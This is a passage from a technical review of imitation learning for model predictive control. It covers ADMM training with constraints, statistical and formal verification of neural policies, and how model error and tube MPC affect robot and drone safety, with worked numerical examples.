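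ADMM-PB therefore also tracks a second quantity, μ times the distance the corrected copy has moved since the previous round. In the single-state example, the policy's output serves as the copy. With μ = 100, it moves by 0.0099 in the first round, so the second quantity is 100 × 0.0099 = 0.99. This is exactly the slope of the task cost at that point, which shows that the policy is still far from the optimum.

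Training stops once both quantities are below their tolerances. For the disagreement r, the test is

‖r‖ ≤ √c · ε₁ + ε₂ · max(‖rollout‖, ‖copy‖),

where c is the number of values compared and ε₁ and ε₂ are tolerances that the engineer chooses. In the point-mass experiment c was 12,000, and its square root is about 110. With ε₁ = 0.001, the first term alone would allow one speed to differ by 0.11 metres per second if all the other values matched, and the speed limit was only 0.5. An engineer who cares about the worst violation should check the largest entry of r as well.

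In convex problems with linear coupling, small values of both quantities also bound how far the cost can be from its optimum. Giacomelli and colleagues warn that the test is only a heuristic for ADMM-PB. But the corrected copy always respects the limits, so a small disagreement still means that the rollouts in the training scenarios nearly respect them too, whether or not the algorithm has converged.

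The same two quantities can guide the choice of μ. A rule called residual balancing raises μ when the disagreement exceeds the second quantity by more than a chosen factor, and lowers μ when the reverse is true. In the point-mass experiment, μ rose until round 508 and the disagreement met its tolerance in round 868. The algorithm then lowered μ, and training ended after 1,150 rounds. The chosen factor had almost no effect on the residuals. Since ADMM-PB stores its multipliers divided by μ, it has to rescale them whenever μ changes.

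A very large μ makes the minimisation harder. The augmented Lagrangian becomes steep in directions that change the disagreement, but stays nearly flat in directions that change only the task cost. Gradient steps short enough for the steep directions make very little progress along the flat ones.

### Constraints that cannot all hold

All of the theorems above assume that a solution exists. Suppose u is how hard a car brakes, and the task cost ½u² is lower for gentler braking. An acceleration limit requires u ≤ 1, but stopping before a pedestrian requires u ≥ 1.2. No value of u satisfies both constraints, so the problem is infeasible.

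With μ = 1 and both multipliers starting at zero, the augmented Lagrangian method produces controls of 0.6, 0.9, 1.03 and 1.08 in its first four rounds, then settles at 1.1. Each constraint is still violated by 0.1 there, so each multiplier keeps growing by 0.1 per round, reaching about 9.7 and 10.8 after 100 rounds and 99.7 and 100.8 after 1,000. The multipliers never converge, but their difference settles at 1.1, which balances the slope of the task cost.

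Dai and Zhang (2021) studied this behaviour for convex problems in *The Augmented Lagrangian Method Can Approximately Solve Convex Optimization*. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor (2025) prove in *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems and diverging proximal-point algorithms* that, under mild assumptions, the method converges to solutions of the "closest feasible problem". This problem has the same cost, but its constraints are shifted by the smallest amount that makes them compatible. In the braking example, they become u ≤ 1.1 and u ≥ 1.1.

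Solving the closest feasible problem may give a poor result. At 1.1, for example, the car exceeds its acceleration limit and still hits the pedestrian.

### Giving one constraint priority

Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026), in *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, propose giving the constraints different penalty weights. With weight μ₁ on the acceleration limit and μ₂ on the stopping requirement, the control settles at the weighted average

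u = (1·μ₁ + 1.2·μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂).

Equal weights give u = 1.1, and weighting stopping three times as heavily gives u = 1.15. As μ₁/μ₂ goes to zero, u approaches 1.2, the value at which the car stops in time and exceeds its acceleration limit by no more than necessary.

The hierarchical method shrinks this ratio each round. Andrews and colleagues prove that the policy comes to satisfy the high-priority constraints exactly. Among the policies that do so, it minimises the violation of the low-priority constraints, and it uses any remaining freedom to imitate the expert as closely as possible. If all the constraints are compatible, the method solves the original problem. The low-priority weights must add up to infinity over all rounds, so they can't shrink too fast. A weight of 5/(i + 1) in round i meets this condition, but one that halves every round doesn't.

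The theorem assumes that the high-priority constraints are feasible on their own and that all the constraints are convex. The available policies must also form a convex set, so that the average of any two policies is another available policy. Fixed-size networks don't have this property. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this, but report that the conclusions remain informative in practice. They prove the result for joint minimisation and think it could probably be extended to ADMM, but they haven't investigated this.

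Their experiment uses a simulated car on an oval track where a pedestrian may suddenly appear at a crossing. The expert is a simple controller rather than a trajectory optimiser. It steers towards a point ahead on its path, with random noise added, and brakes at a random strength between 2 and 3 when it detects the pedestrian. The low-priority constraint limits total acceleration to 2.5. The high-priority constraint requires a deceleration of at least v²/(2d), the minimum needed to stop from speed v within distance d. At a speed of 1.9 and a distance of 0.6, the required deceleration is 3.0, which exceeds the limit of 2.5, so the two constraints conflict.

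Andrews and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 expert trajectories and evaluated them in 2,000 runs of 13 seconds. Training took 15 rounds, numbered from i = 0.

| Driver | Weight on acceleration limit | Weight on braking requirement | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | – | 18% |
| Hierarchical method | 5/(i + 1) | 15 | 0% |
| Equal priority | 15 | 15 | 14% |
| Acceleration limit only | 5/(i + 1) | None | 31% |

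The network trained with only the acceleration limit had more collisions than its expert because it had learned to brake too gently. When the two constraints had equal priority, the network violated both, though less than the expert did. Only the hierarchical method avoided every collision, and it exceeded the acceleration limit when necessary to do so. Even 2,000 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.15 per cent.

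These results agree with the theory, but they don't show how much the hierarchy contributed. By the last round, the acceleration limit had a weight of one third in the hierarchical method and 15 in the equal-priority version. A network trained with only the braking requirement might also have avoided every collision, perhaps with higher accelerations, but Andrews and colleagues didn't test one. The experiment also had no agreement constraint. The expert's data stayed fixed and the multipliers acted directly on the network's outputs, so it is unclear how well the hierarchy would work when a trajectory optimiser adapts its plans.

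### When the network is too small

The limits can also be compatible within each task but impossible for one policy to satisfy across all tasks. In the two-state example, with policy θx and the limit u ≤ 1, suppose we also require u ≥ 0.8 at x = 1. The optimiser's solution, u = 1 at both states, still satisfies every limit. But the policy needs θ ≥ 0.8 to meet the new requirement and θ ≤ 0.5 to meet the old limit at x = 2.

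With μ = 1, ADMM reaches u₁ = 0.8, u₂ = 1 and θ = 0.56 in the first round and stays there. The policy outputs 0.56 and 1.12, which breaks both limits, while the plans satisfy both in every round. The multipliers change by 0.24 and −0.12 per round, so after 100 rounds they are 24 and −12. The braking example shows the same symptom, but here the limits themselves don't conflict. Andrews and colleagues define infeasibility in terms of the available policies, so their definition includes this case.

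Residual balancing makes the problem worse because the disagreement stays the same while the policy no longer moves, so the rule keeps raising μ. If it doubles μ each round, μ is about a million times its original value after 20 rounds, and the minimisations become numerically difficult.

To find the cause, an engineer can run the optimiser on each task without the agreement constraint. If it finds no legal plan for some task, the limits may conflict, and someone has to decide which takes priority. If every task has a legal plan, the policy is the more likely cause. In the two-state example, one extra weight is enough, because the policy θx + b outputs 1 at both states when θ = 0 and b = 1. A network stuck in a poor local minimum can produce the same symptom, so retraining from different initial weights is worth trying before enlarging the network.

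A larger network doesn't help if it lacks the information it needs. In Montgomery and Levine's blind peg task, the teachers had to change their behaviour instead.

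## What can be proved or checked about the finished policy?

An engineer can test a finished policy from random starting states, use multipliers to check each command as the robot runs, search a whole region of states for the policy's worst error, or train the policy together with a proof of its safety. Statistical tests work for systems of any size but always leave some probability of failure. The proofs described below cover every state in a region, but only for small networks and simple dynamics. All these checks depend on the dynamics model, except for tests run on the physical robot.

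### From control error to state error

A certificate is a quantity that someone can check independently of training and that implies a safety or stability property. The training residual isn't a certificate because it covers only the training states. For example, the converged policy 0.5x from the two-state example has a residual of zero but breaks the limit at x = 3.

To turn a small control error into a safety claim, we need to know how errors grow while the policy is in control. Suppose the teacher is a controller κ(x) that gives a control for every state, as MPC does, and not just a stored plan. Start two copies of the robot in the same state, one driven by the teacher and the other by the policy, and let eₜ be the distance between their states at step t. The bound uses two constants:

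- L is the Lipschitz constant of the teacher's closed loop. If the teacher drives two copies that are a distance d apart, they are at most L·d apart one step later.
- Lᵤ limits the effect of a control error. Changing the control by δ changes the next state by at most Lᵤ·δ.

Assume that the policy's control is within ε of the teacher's at every state the policy visits. If x is the policy's state and z the teacher's, then

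eₜ₊₁ = ‖f(x, π(x)) − f(z, κ(z))‖

≤ ‖f(x, κ(x)) − f(z, κ(z))‖ + ‖f(x, π(x)) − f(x, κ(x))‖

≤ L·eₜ + Lᵤ·ε.

The copies start together, so after T steps

e_T ≤ Lᵤ·ε·(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.01, Lᵤ = 1 and 50 steps, the bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and 11.6 for L = 1.1. For L = 0.9, the bound never exceeds 0.1, however long the task lasts, so a teacher that stays at least 0.1 away from every obstacle leaves enough room for the policy's errors. For L = 1.1, doubling the task to 100 steps raises the bound to about 1,400.

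The assumptions are hard to check because ε must bound the policy's error at every state it visits. There may also be no finite L. If the teacher passes an obstacle on the left from one state and on the right from a neighbouring one, its control jumps between them, and two copies of the system that start almost together can be far apart after one step.

### Testing from random starting states

Statistical testing avoids these constants. The engineer runs the policy from random starting states and counts the runs that violate a limit. If the true violation rate were 1 per cent or more, the probability of n clean runs in a row would be at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1 per cent at n = 459. So 459 independent runs without a violation support a rate below 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. In general, to support a rate below p with confidence 1 − β, the number of clean runs must be at least

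n = ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − p)).

For a rate below 0.1 per cent, this gives 4,603 runs. The number of runs does not depend on the number of joints or the size of the network, which is the method's main advantage. If each run takes five seconds, 459 runs take 38 minutes and 4,603 take 6.4 hours, not counting the time to reset the robot. An engineer who decides beforehand to tolerate one violation needs 662 runs instead of 459.

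The result applies only to starting states drawn in the same way as in the test. In the two-state example, the policy 0.5x passes every test if we draw x at random between 0 and 2, but fails about a third of them if we draw x between 0 and 3. The steps within a run don't count as independent tests, and a run without violations doesn't show what would have happened had it lasted longer. A policy with a violation rate of 1 per cent has about a 1 per cent chance of passing, so an engineer who keeps retraining and retesting will eventually accept a bad one.

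Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, combine such a test with a teacher that tolerates control errors. Their MPC uses constraint tightening, which means that it plans against stricter limits than the real ones. They assume that some feedback controller can pull nearby trajectories together, so that a suitable measure of the distance between them shrinks by a factor √ρ at each step. The planner then reduces the permitted range at step k of its plan by the fraction

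sₖ = s₁(1 + √ρ + … + √ρᵏ⁻¹).

This is the same sum as in the error bound, with √ρ in place of L. The test system was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables (temperature and concentration) and one control (coolant flow). With ρ = 0.9913 and s₁ = 0.0022, the planner could use only about 73 per cent of the permitted range at the end of its 180-step plan. In return, the controller could tolerate errors of up to 0.0051 in the coolant flow, which ranged from 0 to 2.

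Hertneck and colleagues note that an earlier method, which tightened the limits using Lipschitz constants, would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹ on this reactor. That is far smaller than the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic, so no network could meet it.

They then tested the network from random starting states. A run passed if the network's control stayed within the allowed error of the MPC's at every step until the reactor reached a small region around its target. A simple controller with its own guarantee can take over there, so a pass implies that the reactor also respects its limits after the run ends. This is a stronger result than a fixed-length run with no violations, but it requires an MPC solution at every step. The MPC took 0.71 seconds on average, compared with 3 milliseconds for the network.

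Of 34,980 runs, 99.87 per cent passed. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one, puts the gap between the observed and true pass rates at no more than

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) = 0.0087

with confidence 1 − δ = 99 per cent. The true pass rate was therefore at least 99 per cent. The whole procedure, including training, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

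Hoeffding's inequality is very cautious. Even with no failures, it would need 26,492 runs to support a failure rate below 1 per cent, whereas an exact calculation needs 459. With the reactor's roughly 45 failures, an exact calculation puts the failure rate below 0.2 per cent. The margin from this caution also covers a technical weakness in the procedure, which lets the engineer add runs until the test passes, although the inequality assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance.

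*Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) applies the inequality directly to whether each run was stable and respected its limits, so the test doesn't need an MPC solution for comparison. By default, the score weights stability and constraint satisfaction equally, which can hide failures. If every run is stable but 2 per cent violate a limit, the average score is still 99 per cent. Counting only the runs that pass both tests would avoid this.

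*Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019) adapts the method of Hertneck and colleagues to a robot arm and reserves part of the permitted error for differences between the model and the real system. The test may be hard to pass in practice. *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (2023), a review, describes a 2020 application whose controller worked well and ran 200 times faster than the original, but had difficulty passing at high probability levels.

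### Multipliers as certificates

Multipliers can show how close a solution is to the best possible one. If the multipliers on inequality limits are zero or above, the minimum of the cost plus the multiplier terms is a lower bound on the best possible cost. This result, called weak duality, holds because the multiplier terms are zero or negative at any permitted solution.

In the two-state example, the agreement multipliers converged to 0.5 and −0.25. The function to minimise is

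½(u₁ − 1)² + ½(u₂ − 2)² + 0.5(u₁ − θ) − 0.25(u₂ − 2θ),

with neither control above 1. The terms in θ cancel, the minimum is at u₁ = 0.5 and u₂ = 1, and its value is 0.625. The trained policy has exactly this cost, so no other policy of the form θx can do better at these two states while respecting the limit. For a neural network, the same argument would require the global minimum over all weights, which is usually out of reach. These multipliers also apply only to the training states.

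Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Policy Learning for Model Predictive Control*, instead use the multipliers on the planner's own limits and train a second network to predict them for new states. The first network outputs a whole plan rather than a single control. At each step, the controller checks that

- the plan respects all the limits;
- the predicted multipliers aren't negative;
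- the plan's cost exceeds the lower bound from the multipliers by no more than a chosen tolerance.

If all three hold, the robot applies the plan's first control. Otherwise a backup controller takes over.

At x = 2, for example, the optimiser minimises ½(u − 2)² subject to u ≤ 1, and the best cost is 0.5. A multiplier ν ≥ 0 on the limit gives a lower bound of ν − ½ν² on that cost. Suppose the first network outputs u = 0.9, which costs 0.605, and the second outputs ν = 0.8, which gives a bound of 0.48. The difference shows, without finding the best control, that the cost of u = 0.9 is within 0.125 of the best cost. The true difference is 0.105. A poor prediction from the second network, such as ν = 0.2, would lower the bound to 0.18 and might lead the controller to reject a good control, but no non-negative multiplier can make a bad control pass.

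The multipliers certify only the cost, so safety depends on checking the plan against the limits. This check is possible because the network outputs the whole plan rather than a single torque.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car chassis controller that chose a yaw moment, a roll moment and a lateral force. The two networks took 20 inputs, including the car's state and speed, and planned three steps ahead. Both networks were very small, with layers of 15 and 5 units. Before use, each had to pass 3,216 random tests, a number that comes from the same formula as the 459 runs but with a much higher confidence level. In another 100,000 random cases, the median gap between cost and lower bound was 0.0084, and the gap exceeded the tolerance of 1 in 0.005 per cent. Evaluating the policy took 0.023 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the faster of two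 standard solvers. A follow-up, *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks* (2019), reports speed-ups of up to 62 times on a laptop and 10 times on a car's control unit.

The chassis problem limited the controls and how fast they could change, but it didn't include the harder kind of constraint, limits on the car's state. The method also needs a convex planning problem, which rules out most obstacle avoidance. Finally, it needs a backup controller that is safe wherever the check might fail. Zhang and colleagues leave the choice of backup to the application and say that one is generally available in practice.

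Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Compression of Long ADMM Trajectory for Multiparametric Quadratic Program*, apply a similar check to larger convex problems. Their system, TQPNet, predicts a plan and its multipliers, then refines them with a few steps of ADMM, which here solves a single planning problem rather than enforcing agreement between a policy and an optimiser. The system then computes how far the result is from satisfying the optimality conditions, and runs more ADMM steps if this residual is above a tolerance.

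This residual is more informative than a training residual because it applies to the problem the robot faces at that moment. It is zero only when the plan is optimal and therefore satisfies the limits. A small non-zero residual still allows small violations. On a simulated four-legged robot, whose planning problem had 192 unknowns and 384 limits, fewer than 20 refinement steps brought the largest violation below 0.01 but not to zero.

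Meeting a strict tolerance also takes longer. Wu and colleagues report average times of 1.2 to 1.9 milliseconds for random planning problems with up to 2,800 unknowns and limits combined, but with only 10 refinement steps. In a separate test with 100 unknowns, reaching a residual of 10⁻⁷ took a median of 2,778 steps from the best network's prediction and 4,729 without a network. The network cut the median by about 41%, but the number of steps was no longer small or fixed.

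The runtime check matters most when conditions change, because a policy without one would apply its controls even when their error is large. Wu and colleagues trained a network on problems whose parameters lay between −1 and 1, then tested it on a range three times as wide. With 10 refinement steps, its median error rose from about 6 to 35 per cent.

### Searching every state in a region

A solver can find the worst state in a whole region, instead of relying on samples, if the network is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), as many are. A ReLU outputs max(0, v) for an input v, so it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output v. Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear function, and its largest value over a region with flat sides is easy to find.

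Take the policy

π(x) = 0.5x − 0.5·max(0, x − 2),

which has a single ReLU. If x is at most 2, the unit is off and the output is 0.5x, which is at most 1. If x is above 2, the unit is on and the output is exactly 1. These two cases prove that the policy respects the limit u ≤ 1 for every x. The policy 0.5x has the same outputs at x = 1 and x = 2, and therefore the same residual of zero. Over the range from 0 to 3, the same search finds that 0.5x exceeds the limit by 0.5 at x = 3. The search therefore distinguishes a safe policy from an unsafe one where the residual can't, and also returns a state that the engineer can add to the training data.

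For larger networks, a mixed-integer program does the sorting into cases. It gives each unit a variable b that is 0 or 1. If the unit's input v always lies between −M and M, its output w satisfies

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w ≤ M·b, w ≤ v + M(1 − b).

These conditions force w = 0 when b = 0 and w = v when b = 1. The solver then searches for the state and b values that give the largest violation.

The same program can find the largest difference between the policy and its teacher over a region, and that difference would be the ε in the error bound. This works if the teacher is an MPC with linear dynamics, linear limits and a quadratic cost, because its controls are also a piecewise linear function of the state.

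To prove that a robot remains safe over time, the solver has to show that every state in some safe region leads to a state in the same region. In the model, the robot then never leaves the region. With linear dynamics, this takes only a few more equations. Nonlinear dynamics, such as those of the seven-joint arm, need piecewise approximations with their own error bounds, which add cases for the solver to check.

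The main obstacle is the number of cases. A network with two hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each has 2⁵¹² on/off combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Most of them can't occur, and solvers rule out large groups at once, but the worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of units. Giacomelli and colleagues, citing Karg and Lucia's 2019 work, describe mixed-integer verification as rigorous but computationally demanding and often hard to scale.

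Listing the linear pieces of the MPC itself leads to a similar difficulty. Wu and colleagues counted 3,123 pieces for a problem with only four parameters, and finding the right piece took 4.1 milliseconds, longer than running their network. Listing the pieces became impractical for their larger problems.

### Training the policy and its proof together

In *Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Yin, Seiler and colleagues (2020) replace each unit's exact response with a range that contains it, so they don't have to list cases. They use ADMM to train the network so that a safety proof holds for every response in that range.

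For example, the one-state system xₜ₊₁ = 1.1xₜ + uₜ grows by 10 per cent per step without control. Suppose the policy is π(x) = −0.8 tanh(x). When x is between −2 and 2, tanh(x) lies between 0.48x and x, so the next state is between 0.3 and 0.72 times the present one. Every trajectory that starts in that range therefore stays in it and approaches zero. The proof uses only the two lines, 0.48x and x, that bound tanh(x).

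The range matters because tanh levels off at 1. At x = 8, the control of −0.8 just cancels the growth, and from any higher state x grows without bound. Lines that enclose the curve for all x would have to include the response 0, which is the same as no control, so they couldn't prove stability.

For a system with several states, Yin and colleagues measure the distance from the target by V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a matrix that the solver chooses. Each unit has an input vᵢ and an output wᵢ, and its response lies between the lines αᵢvᵢ and βᵢvᵢ. The product (wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) is then never negative. The central condition is

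V(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ) + Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ − αᵢvᵢ)(βᵢvᵢ − wᵢ) < 0

for all states and unit outputs that aren't all zero, where the λᵢ are multipliers of zero or more. Since the sum can't be negative for the real network, V must decrease at every step. This is the same reasoning as in weak duality. With linear dynamics, the left side is a quadratic function of the state and the unit outputs, so the whole condition becomes a single matrix inequality.

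A further inequality requires the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 to lie within the state limits. Because V only decreases, a robot that starts in this ellipsoid stays inside it, respects the limits at every step and converges to the target. The proof covers every state in the ellipsoid, including those that never appeared in training.

When the weights are fixed, finding P and the λᵢ is a convex problem. An engineer can therefore run this check on a network trained by any method, as long as the network and dynamics have the required form. Searching for the weights at the same time makes the problem non-convex. Yin and colleagues introduce new unknowns, Q and R, that make the inequality convex again, and link them to the weights through the equation

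T(θ)Q = R,

where T(θ) is a rearrangement of the network's weights. Each round of ADMM then has three steps:

1. Adjust the weights to imitate the expert while keeping T(θ)Q close to R.
2. Find values of Q and R that satisfy the inequalities, stay close to the network and make the ellipsoid large.
3. Add the remaining difference, multiplied by the penalty weight, to the multipliers on this equation.

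This resembles PLAL, but the network has to agree with a set of numbers for which the proof holds, not with a plan. The optimiser that produced the training data doesn't change.

Yin and colleagues say that any converged solution gives a safe controller. But ADMM isn't guaranteed to converge here, and their runs ended with a distance between T(θ) and its certified counterpart of 0.17 for a pendulum, and 0.14 and 0.08 in two runs for a road vehicle. The strict inequality allows some error, but not necessarily that much. An engineer should therefore fix the final weights and run the convex check on them, which would settle the question even if ADMM hadn't converged.

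The examples were all small. The pendulum and a scale-model aircraft each had two states, and the vehicle had four. Each network had two layers, with 10 units per layer for the pendulum and vehicle and 16 for the aircraft. For the aircraft, the certified region was larger than the expert's own, because training rewards a large ellipsoid as well as accurate imitation. These two aims conflict, so giving the ellipsoid five times as much weight in the vehicle example enlarged it by about 10 per cent but made the vehicle follow the expert less closely.

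The method also restricts the policy. Yin and colleagues set all the network's bias terms to zero so that its output is zero at the target. With tanh units, the policy's response to −x must then be the exact opposite of its response to x. The state limits must also be symmetric around the target and have flat sides, so they cannot represent an obstacle on only one side of the robot.

The dynamics must also be linear. The pendulum's angle limit was 2.5 radians, where a linear model overstates the torque from gravity about fourfold. The proof is valid for the linear model, but a real pendulum behaves very differently at such angles.

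Computing time would be a serious problem for the seven-joint arm. R has about 500 entries for the vehicle but about 273,000 for an arm with 14 states, seven controls and 512 units. The solver's time grows with the cube of the number of entries, so each round would take more than 100 million times as long for the arm.

### Stability without constraint satisfaction

In ADMM-PB, the controller's design keeps the system stable whatever the weights are. As Giacomelli and colleagues point out, this guarantee therefore holds in every round, whether or not ADMM converges.

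The controller compares each measured state with the state the model predicted. The difference is the disturbance at that step, and the starting state counts as the first disturbance. The network computes its controls from these disturbances instead of from the state. If the model is exact, the disturbances don't depend on the controls, so the controls can't feed back on themselves and grow. The robot must already be stable without the network, if necessary with the help of a simple controller, and the network must be of a type whose output dies away when the disturbances do.

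A stable controller can still violate a state limit. Consider the system xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + uₜ, which starts at x = 1 and has a state limit of 1. An ordinary feedback policy u = 5x would multiply the state by 5.9 at every step. Suppose instead that the control is five times the latest disturbance, with the initial state counted as the first disturbance. The first control is 5, and the state jumps to 5.9. If there are no further disturbances, the later controls are zero and the state falls by 10 per cent per step, so it takes another 17 steps to get back within its limit.

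Stability therefore doesn't imply constraint satisfaction. Stopping ADMM-PB early preserves the stability guarantee, but any constraint violations depend on how much the rollouts still differ from their corrected copies. Stopping the method of Yin and colleagues early can leave the network with no proof of either property, although a successful proof covers both stability and the constraints.

ADMM-PB works with nonlinear dynamics as long as the two conditions above hold, but its structure can limit performance. In theory, this structure can represent every controller that keeps the system stable, but a finite network represents only some of them and may leave out the best one. The stability argument also relies on an exact model. If the model's predictions are wrong, part of each measured "disturbance" comes from the robot's own controls, which brings back the feedback loop that the design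 removed.

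## What do model error and the sim-to-real gap do to safety?

An optimiser plans with a model of the robot, so a policy that agrees with the optimiser inherits the model's errors. Training can't reveal these errors if the simulator uses the same equations as the optimiser's model. Engineers can leave a safety margin, train on many versions of the model or correct the model while the robot runs, but each remedy works only for errors of the kind and size it allows for. There have been few tests on physical robots, and most were small.

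In the two-state example, the converged policy outputs 0.5 at x = 1 and 1.0, the limit, at x = 2. If the real actuator is 10 per cent stronger than the model predicts, the robot receives 0.55 and 1.1. The second value exceeds the limit, even though the residual is zero and the plan satisfies the constraint in the model.

The simplest form of constraint tightening fixes this by planning against a limit of 1/1.1, or 0.909. Training then gives θ = 0.4545, and the stronger actuator turns the command of 0.909 into 1.0. If the actuator instead matches the model, the robot receives only 0.455 and 0.909, and the task cost rises from 0.625 to 0.744.

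### Where the errors come from

Errors in parameters such as mass or motor strength are the easiest to bound. In *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control*, Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas (2025) planned a four-legged robot's motion using a model whose mass differed by about 0.8 kilograms from that of the robot in their second simulator, because the knee motors had different weights. An engineer can bound errors in mass before the robot moves by weighing it and setting a maximum payload.

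Contact and friction are harder. Zhang, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control of Legged Robots with MuJoCo*, found that the default contact settings of MuJoCo, a widely used simulator, made a standing robot's feet slip in the planner's model. The planned controls became jerky enough to be dangerous on hardware. Changing one setting from 1 to 100 prevented this but raised the time per solver iteration from about 10 to 20 milliseconds. A range for the friction coefficient doesn't give a useful bound on the robot's motion, because a foot that lands one time step earlier than predicted stops abruptly, and for that step the error in its predicted speed is as large as the speed itself.

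Delay is easier to handle if the computer's response time has a guaranteed maximum. At the KUKA arm's speed limit of 2.3 radians per second, a joint turns 2.6 degrees during a 20-millisecond delay.

State estimation errors give the policy the wrong input and can hide a violation from anyone who relies on the same estimate. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested policies on a small race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, but its speed had to be estimated by filtering. On the Go1, *SPiDR* constrained joint angles because the robot measures them accurately. Laboratory tests can show how large estimation errors usually are, but a camera-based estimate may get much worse in poor light.

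Errors caused by parts missing from the model are the hardest to bound. In one simulated test, As and colleagues trained a policy on a simple car model and tested it on a model with tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. Varying the simple model's parameters doesn't add tyre forces to it. An engineer can compare the model's predictions with recordings from the robot, but this measures the error only under the recorded conditions.

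### From model error to a safety margin

Let w be the largest distance between the robot's real next state and the model's prediction after one step. The policy-error bound from the previous section then becomes

eₜ₊₁ ≤ L·eₜ + Lᵤ·ε + w,

where eₜ is now the distance between the real robot under the policy and the model under the teacher. If L is below 1, this distance never exceeds

(Lᵤ·ε + w)/(1 − L).

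With L = 0.9, Lᵤ = 1, ε = 0.01 and w = 0.02, the required margin is 0.3, compared with 0.1 for a perfect model (w = 0). With perfect agreement (ε = 0), the required margin would still be 0.2. If L is 1.1 instead, the bound reaches about 35 after 50 steps and keeps growing.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which every error pushes the robot in the same direction. Errors that change direction partly cancel, but the worst case is plausible because a steady wind or a wrong mass in the model can cause errors in the same direction at every step.

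Tube MPC builds this margin into the planner. It plans a path z with controls v as if there were no disturbance, and adds feedback that pulls the robot back towards the path:

u = v + K(x − z).

For example, suppose a robot moves on a line with xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ + dₜ, where the disturbance dₜ is between −0.03 and 0.03, and K is −0.1. At each step the feedback removes a tenth of the deviation and the disturbance adds up to 0.03. In the worst case the deviation is 0.03, then 0.057, then 0.081, and it approaches 0.3. The robot always stays within 0.3 of its planned path, and this corridor around the path is the tube. If there is a wall at x = 1, the planner must keep z at or below 0.7. It must also reserve 0.03 of the control range for the feedback.

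Stronger feedback narrows the tube. With K = −0.5 it extends only 0.06 to either side, but the network then has to learn a steeper response to small deviations. A wide tube may make the tightened problem infeasible even though the robot might get through. For example, a tube with a total width of 0.6 doesn't fit through a 0.5-wide passage between two obstacles.

The disturbance can include the network's own errors. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) sizes the tube for a two-wheeled balancing robot using an assumed bound on how far the network departs from the MPC. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) chooses an error ε first and designs the training to keep the network within ε of the MPC. If the MPC tolerates control errors of that size, the system remains stable and the planning problem feasible, with no need to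 test the error separately after training. These margins cover only the network's error, so an engineer still has to add room for model error.

### Copying a tube controller

In *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained a network with two layers of 32 units to fly a multirotor drone. The network imitated a controller that planned three seconds ahead and allowed for wind-like forces of up to 30 per cent of the drone's weight.

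A tube controller can supply many training examples from one demonstration. The tube covers the states that disturbances could push the drone into, and the feedback formula gives the control for each one without another optimisation. Tagliabue and colleagues drew a box around the tube and took the centre of each face. With eight state variables, this gives 16 extra examples per time step, or 1,120 for a seven-second demonstration of 70 steps. The network therefore learns how the teacher responds to deviations, much as it does when PLAL matches feedback gains, but over a region sized for the expected disturbances.

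In simulation, the drone had to fly a figure of eight for seven seconds. The demonstrations contained no wind, except in the versions with domain randomisation, which applied random disturbances during training. The tests applied forces of about 25 to 30 per cent of the drone's weight. A flight counted as successful only if the drone never violated a limit on its state, so this experiment measured constraint satisfaction directly. The table gives success rates after 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the next column gives the number of demonstrations at which a method first reached full success.

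| Training method | Success in wind | Demonstrations needed, wind | Demonstrations needed, wrong drag coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | under 1% | not reached | 6 |
| DAgger | 98% | 7 | 6 |
| Plain imitation with domain randomisation | 95% | 14 | 9 |
| DAgger with domain randomisation | 100% | 10 | 6 |
| Plain imitation with tube examples | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| DAgger with tube examples | 100% | 1 | 1 |

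All six methods copied the same robust teacher, yet plain imitation almost always failed in wind. The margin in the teacher's plan did not help until the network had also learned how to respond away from the planned path. The test with a wrong drag coefficient was easier, and every method eventually succeeded in all flights.

Tagliabue and colleagues ran 160 test flights for each number of demonstrations, 20 for each of eight random seeds. Even if all 160 flights succeeded and were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. The tube guarantees the teacher's behaviour under bounded disturbances, but the guarantee doesn't extend to the network, whose error nobody bounded.

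Networks trained from a single simulated demonstration then flew a physical drone. A leaf blower pushed the hovering drone well away from its target position but did not destabilise it. With three leaf blowers running, the drone still followed a figure of eight at up to 3 metres per second. These flights show that the networks can cope with real wind, but not how often they violate constraints.

Tagliabue and How (2023), in *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, extended the method to nonlinear models. With two demonstrations and less than 100 seconds of training, a network learned to flip a real drone through 360 degrees in about half a second. They approximated the controls in the extra examples, so they tightened the limits further to cover the error. They report robustness to perturbations of up to 30 per cent, compared with 3.3 per cent of the drone's weight for an earlier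 guided policy search method, but the two figures come from different tests.

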